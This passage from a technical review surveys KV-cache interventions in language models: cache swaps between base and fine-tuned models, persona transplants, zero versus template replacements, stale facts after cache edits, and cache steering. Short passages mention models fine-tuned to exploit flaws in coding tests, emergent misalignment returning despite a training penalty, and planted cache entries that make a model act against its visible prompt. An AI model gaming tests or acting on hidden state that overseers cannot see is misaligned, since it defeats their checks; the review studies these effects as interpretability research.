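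The rule that capabilities stay in the weights has an important exception. When the base model supplied the cache entries for the answer as well as the prompt, the fine-tuned models did much worse at JSON and parsing. A model halfway through a tree of nested labels has to keep track of what it has opened, and it seems to need its own encoding of its earlier output to do so. Part of the drop came from completions that broke down into repetition loops, such as the same slot label or closing bracket over and over. In the parsing task, 41% of completions from Qwen3.5, 34% from Llama and 17% from Qwen2.5 ended this way. Loops were rare elsewhere, and a judge model gave the completions it checked an average coherence of 97 to 99 out of 100.

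### The tokens that carry the behaviour

To see which prompt tokens matter, Loos and Eberle swapped the cache from the beginning up to position k and moved k forward one token at a time. They then compared the target model's next-token probabilities with those of the unpatched base and fine-tuned models:

```
proximity(k) = D_base / (D_base + D_fine-tuned)
```

D is the average KL divergence between the patched model's probabilities and those of a reference model, either the base or the fine-tuned one. A proximity of 0 means that the patched model matches the base, and 1 means that it matches the fine-tuned model. If D is 0.9 for the base and 0.3 for the fine-tuned model, the proximity is 0.75. But if D is 5 for both, the proximity is 0.5, which looks like a halfway point even though the patched model resembles neither. Loos and Eberle warn about this problem. They also warn that a shift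 in probabilities may not show up in freely generated text.

The base model's proximity to the fine-tuned model rose in jumps. In Qwen2.5, several conventions shifted early, at tokens in the chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends) and at "Qwen" and the comma after it in the default system prompt. The user's question usually changed little. The template tokens between the question and the answer then caused another shift, which was largest for dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost all of its movement for conventions and dispositions came in the last nine template tokens. By the end of the user's question, the proximity was still only 0.02 to 0.17.

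The template tokens are the same in every training example and give training a consistent place to store a change that affects any answer. However, the sweep is cumulative, so a jump at the last prompt token shows how much its entry adds after all earlier entries have been replaced with the source model's. That entry also contains information the source model took from the earlier tokens, so the jump does not show that the template token could produce the behaviour alone.

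Residual-stream patching points to the same positions and suggests why some behaviours depend more on one group of tokens than the other. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, each under 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. Some behaviours stayed tied to their training prompt, while others spread to every prompt. For two of the behaviours (mentioning goblins and exploiting flaws in coding tests), they replaced the trained model's residual vectors with the base model's, one layer at a time, while it processed the prompt. In models whose behaviour stayed narrow, patching the system prompt and user header removed more of it than patching the assistant header did, and the reverse was true in models whose behaviour spread.

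Emergent misalignment fits the pattern in Loos and Eberle's dispositions, since it is by definition a behaviour that spreads and it depended heavily on the last prompt token. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a case where misalignment returned, at a rate of about 32%, despite a training penalty meant to prevent it. Patching the prompt tokens towards the base model reduced it again, which the paper describes as weak but consistent evidence that the prompt's representations help set up the misaligned answers.

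### Stronger training reduces reliance on the cache

All the fine-tuned models in the four-way table used the same fairly low learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 with other rates, swapping all prompt entries except the last. With LoRA at their default rate of 0.00001, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache. At ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. Across all the rates, the base model answered in German 78% to 97% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Raising the learning rate therefore moved German from "relies on the cache" to "either one is enough".

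Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, followed nearly the same curve at learning rates about 7.7 times lower. At the default rate, a fully fine-tuned model still answered in German 60% to 62% of the time when given the base model's cache. At three times that rate, most of the behaviour arose during generation. The fine-tuned model answered in German 97% of the time with the base model's cache, while the base model did so only 21% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache.

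Misalignment behaved differently from German when Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama on six of the tasks. When the fine-tuned models answered over the base model's prompt cache, conventions now persisted in 62% to 100% of answers, but misalignment fell from 5–8% to at most 2%. When the base model answered over the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, at most 1% of its answers were misaligned. Under this training, neither the prompt cache nor the fine-tuned weights produced much misalignment alone, but the rates are so low and the confidence intervals so wide that this result is suggestive at best.

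Updates to released models involve far more training than these adapters. Tao and colleagues swapped caches between model versions, and in one case a habit did not transfer with the cache. In their retrieval test, an older Qwen3 model scored 0% because it began with reasoning text and reached its eight-token limit before answering. Its successor, using the older model's cache of the context, answered 80% correctly at 512 tokens. The successor processed the question and the end of the prompt itself, so it also supplied the entries at the positions that matter most in Loos and Eberle's experiments.

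Tao and colleagues also found that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0% on the same test with its own cache, but 91% at 2K tokens with the cache of the instruction-trained version. The base version usually failed by restating the question, and the cached context contained an instruction to return only the requested value. The cache may therefore have transferred a convention about how to answer, which let the base version use a retrieval ability it already had, but an accuracy score can't distinguish this from a transfer of the ability itself.

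### Transplanting a persona within one model

Researchers can also use swaps to compare two prompts in the same model. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B system prompts for two characters. Nurse Reyes is a terse emergency-room veteran, and Priya is an anxious coding graduate who apologises a lot. Both received the message "My sourdough starter died. What did I do wrong?"

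Sun and colleagues first had the model answer as Priya and saved its cache at every step. They then had it answer as Reyes, and after each token overwrote some or all of the cache with Priya's entries from the same step. They tested 13 configurations: full replacement, three broad bands of layers, three narrower bands within the middle broad band, two blends of the personas' entries, and four conditions that shuffled or shifted Reyes's own entries. They counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp", and used the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) to detect repetition.

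| Layers replaced | Similarity gap in those layers | Shift at layer 28 | Priya markers per 100 words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

The similarity gap is the cosine similarity of the patched run's values to Priya's, minus their cosine similarity to Reyes's. The shift at layer 28 is positive if the hidden state is closer to the average for Priya than to that for Reyes.

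Replacing the middle layers transferred many of Priya's markers with little repetition. Full replacement produced more markers but also repetitive text like "three months, three months, three months", and replacing the late layers produced even more repetition. Among the middle layers, replacing only layers 9–12 gave 0.5 markers per 100 words, layers 13–16 gave 5.6 and layers 17–20 gave 6.2. Replacing all three groups together gave 15.5, more than the sum of their separate results, so no single group accounts for the persona. Shuffling or shifting the entries produced almost no markers, as expected, because those conditions contained nothing from Priya.

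Sun and colleagues conclude that similar internal vectors do not guarantee similar behaviour. The first column is weak evidence for this because it measures the same layers into which they inserted Priya's values. The patched values have a similarity of exactly 1 to Priya's, so the gap is 1 minus the similarity between the two personas, and it would be high whatever the model wrote. The layer-28 measure is a better test. It separated the early layers, which had no effect on the persona, from the other three conditions. But those three had nearly equal shifts and very different text, so the measure predicted whether Priya would appear and not how strongly or fluently.

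The transplant is confounded because Priya's cache contains the words she wrote as well as her system prompt. Entries for "um" and "I'm so sorry" could lead the model to produce similar phrases even if no persona was transferred. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control using two caches that covered the same sequence of tokens and differed only in the system prompt. At each step, they computed the same token's entry under both prompts and replaced Reyes's version with Priya's in the chosen layers.

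With stricter word matching, the shift at layer 28 barely changed when the middle layers were replaced, from +3.83 to +3.60. It fell from +3.96 to +2.83 for full replacement, and stayed on Reyes's side when the early layers were replaced. Imported words therefore cannot explain the whole internal shift, though they may explain much of the effect on the text. The same matching cut the marker rate under full replacement from about 22 per 100 words to 3.3, while replacing the middle layers still gave 10.7. The shared words also came from the patched run, so they were not independent of the intervention.

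The sample is very small, with one question and one pair of personas, chosen because they lie unusually far apart. Each configuration has ten generations of 50 tokens. The 0.3 markers for the early layers come from a single match in ten short answers, and that match disappeared under stricter matching. The similarity gaps come from one generation each. Many of Priya's markers are hesitations, so text that breaks down can score as more like her. In a follow-up with three to five longer generations per condition, the middle-layer transplant produced 11.9 markers per 100 words, close to the 11.7 of an ordinary Priya run, while full replacement produced 26.9. The experiment suggests that the middle layers are a good place to look for a persona in this model, but it gives little reason to expect the same layers to matter for other personas.

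### Zeros or a neutral template

The result of a swap can depend on what replaces the original entries. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) tested when a model still needs the cache entries of its prompt. They replaced these entries in all layers above a chosen cutoff, either at the start of the answer or after the model had generated some of it. One replacement was all zeros. The other, called "blank", came from a prompt of the same length that kept the normal chat template but repeated the token "a" in place of the user's text.

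Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, normally solves 90% of the test's school arithmetic problems. When layers 30 and above were swapped from the start of the answer, accuracy was 88% with the blank entries and 48% with zeros. From layer 33 up, neither replacement did any harm. From layer 27 up, zeros cut accuracy to 1%. When the swap came after 25 generated tokens, accuracy was 87% with the blank entries, but zeros reached that level only when the swap came after about 170 tokens. This late recovery is probably weak evidence that the model tolerates zeros, because the median normal answer was 147 tokens long and many answers would have been complete by then. The blank entries also did better than zeros in the other three models, on arithmetic and on short programming tasks.

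With the blank entries, the model seems to need little more than an ordinary-looking prompt in its upper layers, whereas a test using only zeros would suggest that it needs the user's text there. Zeros can do damage beyond removing information because of how attention is calculated. A zero key gives a score of 0 for every query, and since exp(0) is 1, the token still receives attention, but its zero value contributes nothing. Any token that used to attract most of the attention also loses its advantage. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues note that models concentrate attention on the first few positions, which act as a "sink".

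Take a head that reads an opening token with a score of 5 and a value of 0, three words of the question with scores of 0 and values of 1, and one generated word with a score of 2 and a value of 2. The blank replacement keeps the opening token and gives the three question words a value of 0:

| Entries in the prompt positions | Weight on the opening token | Weight on the generated word | Head output |
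|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 4.7% | 0.11 |
| Blank template | 93.5% | 4.7% | 0.09 |
| Zeros | 8.8% | 64.9% | 1.30 |

In this example, the head normally adds very little. Zeroing the prompt makes its output more than ten times as large, because the attention that used to go to the opening token now goes to the generated word. Similar changes in many heads could explain why the real model produced strings like "dog dog dog dog" after zeroing. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did not isolate this cause, and their design cannot show whether the blank entries help because of the template's role markers, the prompt's length, the token positions or the opening tokens.

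Researchers who remove attention heads face the same choice between zeros and averages. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average over reference texts and a part specific to the current input. Setting the output to zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the input-specific part. Using the average also lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out. The two methods can give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads most important for arithmetic word problems in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Zeroing the outputs of five heads disturbs the model much less than zeroing the prompt's cache entries for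 every head in several layers, which also changes how those heads distribute their attention.

The blank template isn't perfectly neutral either. In one programming task, with the cache swapped from layer 27 up, the model wrote a correct formula but named its function "a", which may have leaked from the filler. In an arithmetic problem, it took 10% off the price instead of 30%. The output can be fluent after a swap even when details of the task have been lost.

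Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to sort points by their distance from the origin. After the model had generated 15 tokens, they replaced the prompt's cache entries from layer 12 up with entries from a different prompt. When the new entries came from a prompt about sorting colours by brightness, the model wrote a function with the right name for the original task, but the function computed brightness. When they came from a problem about prime numbers, the model kept the name but searched for primes. The name probably survived because the tokens already generated kept their own cache entries, while the borrowed prompt supplied the task.

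### What a swap can locate

Swapping the whole cache shows when the computation needed for a behaviour happens. If the base model answers in German when given the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, the fine-tuned weights did the necessary computation while processing the prompt. Loos and Eberle's labels "cache" and "weights" can obscure this, because the behaviour labelled "cache" also comes from changed weights. The swap replaces both keys and values at every layer, so it does not show which layers matter, or whether the keys, the values or both do.

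Swapping the cache in only some layers narrows the search, but misses information that other layers have already passed on. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues blanked the prompt from layer 30 up, each new token could still attend to the real question in layers 0 to 29 and carry information about it upwards in its residual stream. The result shows that the upper layers do not need to attend to the question again, but not that the question stops mattering or that the original cache entries in those layers contained no information about it.

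A failed transfer is also evidence only about the cache tested. Loos and Eberle cite work that trained cache entries directly for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. Their own failures with JSON and parsing therefore apply only to caches produced by ordinary fine-tuning, and a cache trained for the purpose might carry more.

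## Why changing one cached fact often fails to change the answer

A shop's support agent may cancel an order only if the order's status is "pending". The prompt gives the status near the top, followed by the policy and a customer's request to cancel. After the model has processed all this, the order ships, so the status changes to "shipped" and the agent should now refuse. The update that takes the least computation recomputes only the keys and values of the status and keeps the rest of the cache. Li (2026) tried this kind of edit in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* and found that the model still acts on the old status.

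The failure follows from the order in which the model fills its cache:

1. During prefill, the model computes keys and values for "pending".
2. The policy's tokens attend to the status. By the end of the rule, the model has both the condition and the status, so it can work out that cancelling is allowed. This result enters the residual vectors of later tokens, such as the full stop after the rule, and therefore their cached keys and values in higher layers.
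3. The edit replaces the entries for "pending" with entries for "shipped". All entries after the status are now stale, including those that reflect permission to cancel.
4. The last token of the prompt determines the action. It can attend to the new status, but the later entries influence it far more, and they still favour cancelling.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the last token gives 2% of its attention to the status and 60% to later tokens that hold the conclusion, and that everything else contributes 0. A value of +1 favours cancelling and −1 favours refusing. Before the edit, the status and the later tokens all have a value of +1, so the output is 0.62. Changing only the status to −1 lowers the output to 0.58, while changing the later tokens too would lower it to −0.62. Editing the status alone therefore makes about 3% of the full change (0.04 out of 1.24).

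### Four versions of the cache

The test prompt that Li prints has the same structure, but the field is the customer's account role. The role changes from "verified_admin" to "suspended_user", and the policy requires the agent to refer a suspended user's request to a trust team. Thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a request for a $40 refund come after the policy. The role takes up two of the prompt's roughly 958 tokens.

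Li compared four cache states and measured how much of the change in the decision each one reproduced:

| Cache state | Entries for the field | Entries after the field | Recovery on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | New | Old | −0.028 |
| Full-downstream | New | Recomputed | 1.0 |
| Oracle | New | From a clean prefill | 1 by definition |

The full recovery in the third row is guaranteed, because entries before the field do not depend on it (Li measured a difference of exactly 0), so recomputing everything from the field onwards recreates the clean cache. The second row is more informative, since the edit moved the decision slightly in the wrong direction. Recovery was also near zero in Gemma-2-9B, at 0.005, but it reached 0.137 in Mistral-7B. Li says the field itself contributes less than 1% to the decision, which is too low for Mistral.

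### The tokens that hold the conclusion

Li looked for the source of the old decision by copying later entries from the clean cache one position at a time and ranking the positions by their effect. Copying the top eight together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, while copying eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In a representative prompt, the positions with the largest effect were at the punctuation that ends the access rule and in the instruction just before the answer.

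The conclusion is sometimes less concentrated. In Gemma and Mistral, on a task with the one-word answers "cancel" and "deny", the top eight positions recovered about 0.95. But eight random positions recovered 0.48 and 0.53, which means that many tokens must have carried useful information.

Probes suggest that the model stores the conclusion before it settles on an answer at the last token. In the first three models, a probe could read the conclusion from a later token 31% to 39% of the way up the layers, while the preference at the last token reached its final direction at 73% to 77%. A small group of attention heads in the upper layers then carries the conclusion to the last token. Patching the outputs of 12 such heads recovered 0.72 to 0.82 of the decision in four models, while patching 12 random heads recovered almost nothing.

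### Testing for a conclusion rather than a copy

The later tokens might only store a copy of the field, which the last token then checks against the rule. To test this, Li kept the role at "verified_admin" and changed one word in the rule, so that one version required escalation for verified administrators and the other for suspended users. The correct actions in the two prompts were therefore opposite, even though the field was the same.

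Copying only the changed word's entries from one prompt to the other moved the decision by at most 0.007 of the full difference. Copying the entries after that word moved it by 0.998 to 1.009 of the difference. The field was the same in both prompts, so the later entries contain more than a copy of the field. They could still contain a copy of the changed rule word, which the model might compare with the field at the last token.

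A second experiment addresses that possibility. Li computed the average difference between the residual vectors for the two conclusions, with both field values equally common for each conclusion. This also balances the rule word, because the field and the conclusion together determine it. In scenarios not used to compute this direction, patching along it recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller in Gemma (0.10) and Mistral (0.07), and close to zero in Qwen3-8B. The experiment used only 12 prompts, but it is good evidence that Llama stores something about the conclusion itself.

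Li also tested a false "note", meaning a conclusion stored in later tokens. The test kept the field and everything before it the same but took the later entries from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The decision followed the inserted entries, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. This mostly confirms the field-only result, because that edit also combines one prompt's field with another prompt's later entries. The new finding is that replacing just eight positions flipped the decision in most cases. The visible text of a prompt can therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do after someone has edited its cache.

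### When the field itself matters

The model can answer a question such as "What is the account role?" without drawing a conclusion, because the last token can copy the answer from the field. Refreshing only the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63 on near-verbatim lookups like this, but at most 0.054 on two-step lookups and conversational versions of the policy task.

Model size may matter too. Li edited a fact in a user-memory document whose cache had been computed separately and spliced into the prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, recomputing only the fact's own entries recovered 0.55 of the decision, much more than in the 8-billion-parameter models. Recomputing 16 later tokens as well raised this to 0.84, and recomputing all the later tokens raised it to 0.94.

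### Repairs that work

Li compared several updates on eight policy tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering directly:

| Update | Probability of the right decision | Share of tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the stale cache | 0 | 0% |
| Refresh the field | 0 | 0.6% |
| Recompute the tokens whose keys and values changed most | 0.13 | 14.5% |
| Append a correction | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Refresh the field and append a correction | 1.00 | 12.6% |
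| Move the field to the end of the prompt | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| Process the whole prompt again | 1.00 | 100% |

The correction is one line placed just before the decision, stating that the role has changed and that the new value overrides any earlier one. The model processes this line afresh, and later tokens can attend to the new value. Restating the value alone worked about as well. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of a safe decision to 0.81.

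Moving the field to the end takes less compute, but the developer has to rewrite the prompt and know in advance which fields will change. Appending a correction also leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged, so it works with prefix caching. In a test on the vLLM server with a policy of about 8,000 tokens, the prefix-cache hit rate was 98.5% with an appended correction and 1% when the new value replaced the old one near the start.

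Changing the model's weights is a poor alternative for facts like these. Li flipped the model's decision on one order twice, once by fine-tuning and once with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in the weights. Both edits also made the model refuse to cancel any of the eight test orders that were still pending, because every request uses the same weights.

Refreshing only the field's cache entries, the edit that requires the least computation, can work if the model reasons before answering. When Qwen3-8B did so, this edit raised its score from 0 to 1.00. The reasoning tokens can attend to the new field and apply the rule again, and their cache entries then contain the new conclusion. Reasoning over an unedited cache does not help, because the field still holds the old value. The edit also moves some computation from prefill to generation. In one recorded case, the model used 926 reasoning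 tokens after the edit, compared with 249 with a clean cache.

This repair is less reliable in other models. In the user-memory tests, the field edit with reasoning led to the right decision 92% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and 98% to 100% of the time in three larger Qwen3 models, but in Llama-3.1-8B an appended correction worked significantly better.

### Why recomputing the important tokens can fail

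Even if eight later tokens hold most of the conclusion, recomputing only those eight may not repair the answer. The 0.74 to 0.79 recovery came from copying their entries out of a clean cache, and a server that already had a clean cache would not need the repair. When Li recomputed selected tokens instead, Qwen3-8B needed about four and Qwen3-4B more than 64.

In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) studied the difference between copying and recomputing. They inserted a short record into about 5,000 tokens of unrelated text. The record gives X the alias A, and a lookup table below it lists the value 4471 for A and 8730 for B. The question is what value X has. Changing X's alias to B changes the answer from 4471 to 8730, although the text of the table stays the same.

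This is a useful outside test of Li's account because the model always processed the question afresh. In Li's prompts, the customer's request was already in the cache, so later tokens could prepare an answer to it. Here, the model had read the table before it saw any question. Mao and colleagues refreshed the alias in every condition and measured how much of the preference for the new answer returned:

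| Additional repair | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 8 most important later positions from a clean cache | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.969 |
| Recompute the same 8 positions | 0.209 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Recompute 32 random later positions | 0.078 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Recompute the 32 positions right after the edit | 0.993 | 1.007 | 0.937 |

The last two rows support Li's claim. Refreshing the alias, even along with 32 random positions, was not enough to change the answer, so the table's tokens must have stored the link between X and the old value.

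The first two rows show why importance is a poor guide to which entries to repair. An entry copied from a fully updated prompt brings in the new information, but a recomputed entry reads the stale entries around it and picks up the old information again. Recomputing a continuous block avoids this because each token can read the updated tokens before it, starting with the new alias.

The recomputed block has to include the text that depends on the edit. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens away, recovery from recomputing the next 32 tokens fell to between 0.01 and 0.09. Recomputing a window at the table's new location recovered about 0.90 in Qwen, 0.64 in Mistral and 0.43 in Llama. Tokens in that window still read stale entries between the alias and the table, which may explain why recovery was incomplete.

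For questions about the edited words themselves, every method recovered 0.98 to 1.00, including the one that added random positions. This fits Li's exception for near-verbatim lookup and is stronger than Li's result. All these figures cover only questions the model could answer with a clean cache, which for Llama included 34 of the 75 two-step questions.

### When the new fact appears later in the text

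Often the old fact stays in the history, and a later record gives the new one. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. One of its side experiments tested whether zeroing the old record's cache entries removes its influence. The researchers used 400 histories per model, in which the later record either replaced or confirmed the old fact. They zeroed the old record's keys, its values or both, and for comparison zeroed the cache entries of an unrelated stretch of text.

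A good edit would make the model favour the new value without harming its other answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore required the lower end of the confidence interval to show an accuracy loss of at most three percentage points, both on questions about confirmed values and on unrelated questions. In the first four models, every kind of zeroing moved preference in the intended direction, but only zeroing values in Qwen3-8B met both requirements.

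Results varied more across five additional models. Zeroing values also passed in Llama-3.1-70B, and all three kinds of zeroing passed in Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid model with a separate running memory that the edit did not change. Gemma 4 26B-A4B met the accuracy criteria when its values were zeroed, but its preference did not clearly change, and it failed under a stricter interval. No kind of zeroing both shifted preference and met the criteria in all nine models.

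These results limit Li's claim that the field's own entries hardly matter. Zeroing the old record changed preferences in most models, even though the later entries were unchanged. The questions are about a recorded value, so answering them is closer to lookup than to applying a policy. The accuracy losses are harder to interpret, because zeroing can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the fact.

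Zhou and colleagues tested the later entries more directly with 600 histories containing chains of facts, and asked one current and one historical question about each. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The model should now answer Pixar when asked who employs the creator, but should still answer Dark Horse Comics when asked about the earlier records.

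They blocked attention to the old record while the model answered. In one condition the later entries stayed as they were, and in the other the model rebuilt them with the old record hidden. Positions were the same in both:

| Model | Current questions, later entries kept | Current, rebuilt | Historical questions, later entries kept | Historical, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 93.7% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
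| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

The drop on historical questions is strong evidence that Li's mechanism also operates outside policy decisions. The model could no longer attend to the old record, but later entries still carried the relation it described. Answers about the current state improved clearly only in the two Qwen models, and most were already right before the rebuild. The old information in later entries therefore interfered with these answers but did not determine them. Removing it also makes questions about the past harder to answer.

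A smaller test stated the old conclusion in the text. A rule assigned a delivery route to each of two zones. The history named a zone and its route, then gave a new zone, and the model had to name the current route. Six of eight models were right every time. Llama-3.1-70B was right in only 18 of 50 cases, but in 49 of 50 when a neutral sentence replaced the one stating the old route. Hiding the old zone raised its score from 18 to 46, and hiding the old route as well raised it to 50.

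A later update was enough for most of these models, which agrees with Li's results for appended corrections. Llama-3.1-70B shows that an update can fail when the text also states the old conclusion. It recovered when only the old zone was hidden, so access to the original fact can matter even when a conclusion drawn from it remains visible.

### Stored information that a model barely uses

Li claims that later tokens store a result and that the model then relies on it. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found a case where the first claim is largely true and the second is not. Their prompts list the item in each box, then give an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and the model has to name the contents of one box. Wu and Shomali blocked attention to the descriptions, so the answer could come only from the cached entries of the swap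 instruction, which names no items.

Three models answered correctly at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then replaced the instruction's cache entries with those from a prompt where the boxes held different items. In Llama-3.2-1B, this moved the logits towards the other prompt's answer in all 32 families of test prompts, by 1.5 on average relative to a control replacement, but the model's answer changed in only one family. The logits shifted further in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but the answer changed in no families for Llama-3.1-8B and three for Mistral-7B.

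The cache nevertheless contained the information. Wu and Shomali trained a small adapter that was active only while the model read and answered the question, so the cache still came from the original model. With the adapter, accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The adapter may have learned to compute the answer from the cached entries rather than look it up, but the entries must still have contained enough information to compute it.

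In a second task, the untrained model used such entries to locate a value, which it then read from the visible text. The prompt sets a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, followed by the operation a = b + 1, so the new value of a is 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the operation's cached entries with those from a prompt that had the same four values but the operation a = c + 1. On prompts of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer that follows from c (21 in this example) 64% of the time, compared with 1% without the replacement. When Wu and Shomali also hid the line that sets c, the model never gave that answer.

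These results partly agree with Li's about location. In Llama-3.1-8B, the address is stored mainly at the variable's name in layers 12 to 15, and Li's conclusion direction worked in layers 12 to 14 of the same model. But refreshing a value's original line should correct a model that fetches the value from that line more easily than one that has already computed an action. Wu and Shomali did not test this edit.

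Prompt order may explain part of the difference. Li's models had processed the customer's request before the end of prefill, while the box question came after the swap. Order cannot explain all of it, because the lookup table of Mao and colleagues also came before the question and still stored the old link.

Untrained models sometimes rely on stored information of this kind. Wu and Shomali gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and blocked its attention to the question while it chose an answer. The model still scored 59.9%, compared with 63.8% when it could attend to the question and 34.6% when it had never seen the question. The cache entries for the answer options already held most of what the model needed, so refreshing only the question's entries would probably leave many answers unchanged.

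## Steering a model by shifting or adding cached vectors

The edits in the previous section failed because later entries had already encoded the old fact. Steering is easier because it targets a general tendency, such as reasoning step by step or writing formally, and the experimenter can place the change where every generated token will attend to it. Researchers have shifted the key and value of a single prompt token, shifted values alone, and added new entries that the model computed from a separate text.

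### One shift after prefill

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, wanted small models to reason before answering without an instruction to do so. Their method, cache steering, works as follows:

1. They write pairs of prompts with solved examples, each pair ending in the same question. In one prompt the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the final answers.
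2. They run the model on every prompt and record the last token's key and value in each layer.
3. They subtract the vectors of the answer-only prompt from those of the reasoning prompt and average over all N pairs.
4. They let the model process a new prompt, then add the averages to one token's entry in every layer.
5. The model generates its answer with no further intervention.

In each layer, the third and fourth steps are:

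```
S_k = (1/N) Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)        S_v = (1/N) Σ (v⁺ − v⁻)

k* = k + c_k S_k               v* = v + c_v S_v
```

Here k⁺ and v⁺ come from the reasoning prompt, k⁻ and v⁻ come from the answer-only prompt, and c_k and c_v set the strength of the shift. Belitsky and colleagues append a neutral token, such as a line break, and shift the cache entry just before it so that the edit can affect the first word of the answer.

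They argue that this is more stable than activation steering, which adds a vector at each new token and passes each addition through all the higher layers. A cached entry passes through no further layers, so shifting it in one layer does not change the same token's entry in the next. But a new token attends to the shifted entries in every layer, and their effects accumulate in its residual vector, much as they did for the question tokens that attended to the borrowed cache in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

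Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Averaged over the models, accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

| Test | "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
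| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

Cache steering raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and beat the step-by-step instruction in 13. The average gain was only 1.3 points, and there was almost none on arithmetic, where written reasoning ought to help most. In these runs the models always output the most likely token. With random sampling, cache steering beat the unsteered model in only 14 combinations.

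Cache steering helped a larger model more, raising Llama-3.1-70B's score on a subset of the MATH competition problems from 66.2% to 73.6%. The step-by-step instruction lowered it to 62.7%. On the 198 hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, cache steering and the instruction each added nine correct answers.

Belitsky and colleagues describe the method as robust to its settings, which they varied for Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge. The unsteered model scores 53.7%. Steering with between 100 and 1,000 prompt pairs gave scores from 53.1% to 55.7%. One solved example per prompt gave 55.8%, and three gave 52.4%. Value strengths above 8 gave less than 52%. These drops are unlike the sudden breakdowns that activation steering can cause, but a poor setting can cancel the whole gain.

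The edit adds almost nothing to the time per token, which stayed at about 10 milliseconds on one H100 processor, compared with about 15 for activation steering. But it makes answers longer, by a factor of 1.8 to 4 across the six models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, wrote 297 tokens on average instead of 156. A server that reuses cached prefixes also has to keep the shifted entries out of other users' requests.

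In a smaller experiment, Belitsky and colleagues built one vector for each of five reasoning styles and tested each vector on 20 questions in a model with 360 million parameters. The intended style appeared in 90% to 95% of answers for numbered steps, if-then chains and analogies, in 35% for a stated strategy followed by a solution, and in 15% for bracketed premises and inferences. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the model rarely saw the bracketed format in training. The style can also transfer without any useful reasoning. Asked what happens when a planet spins faster, the model drew an analogy with Earth and concluded that faster-spinning planets "tend to have more massive cores".

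### Shifting values and leaving keys alone

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, began by shifting both keys and values, and at a strength of 1 only 27% of the outputs were still coherent. He then left the keys unchanged and shifted the values alone:

```
V_steered = V_base + α (V_good − V_bad)        K_steered = K_base
```

V_good and V_bad come from 30 matched pairs of code examples. The good version of each handles errors and the bad one skips the checks. Pustovit applied the shift to 15 coding tasks and counted defensive patterns in the result on a scale from 0 to 9:

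| Strength α | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: valid code | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Llama-3.1-8B: valid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
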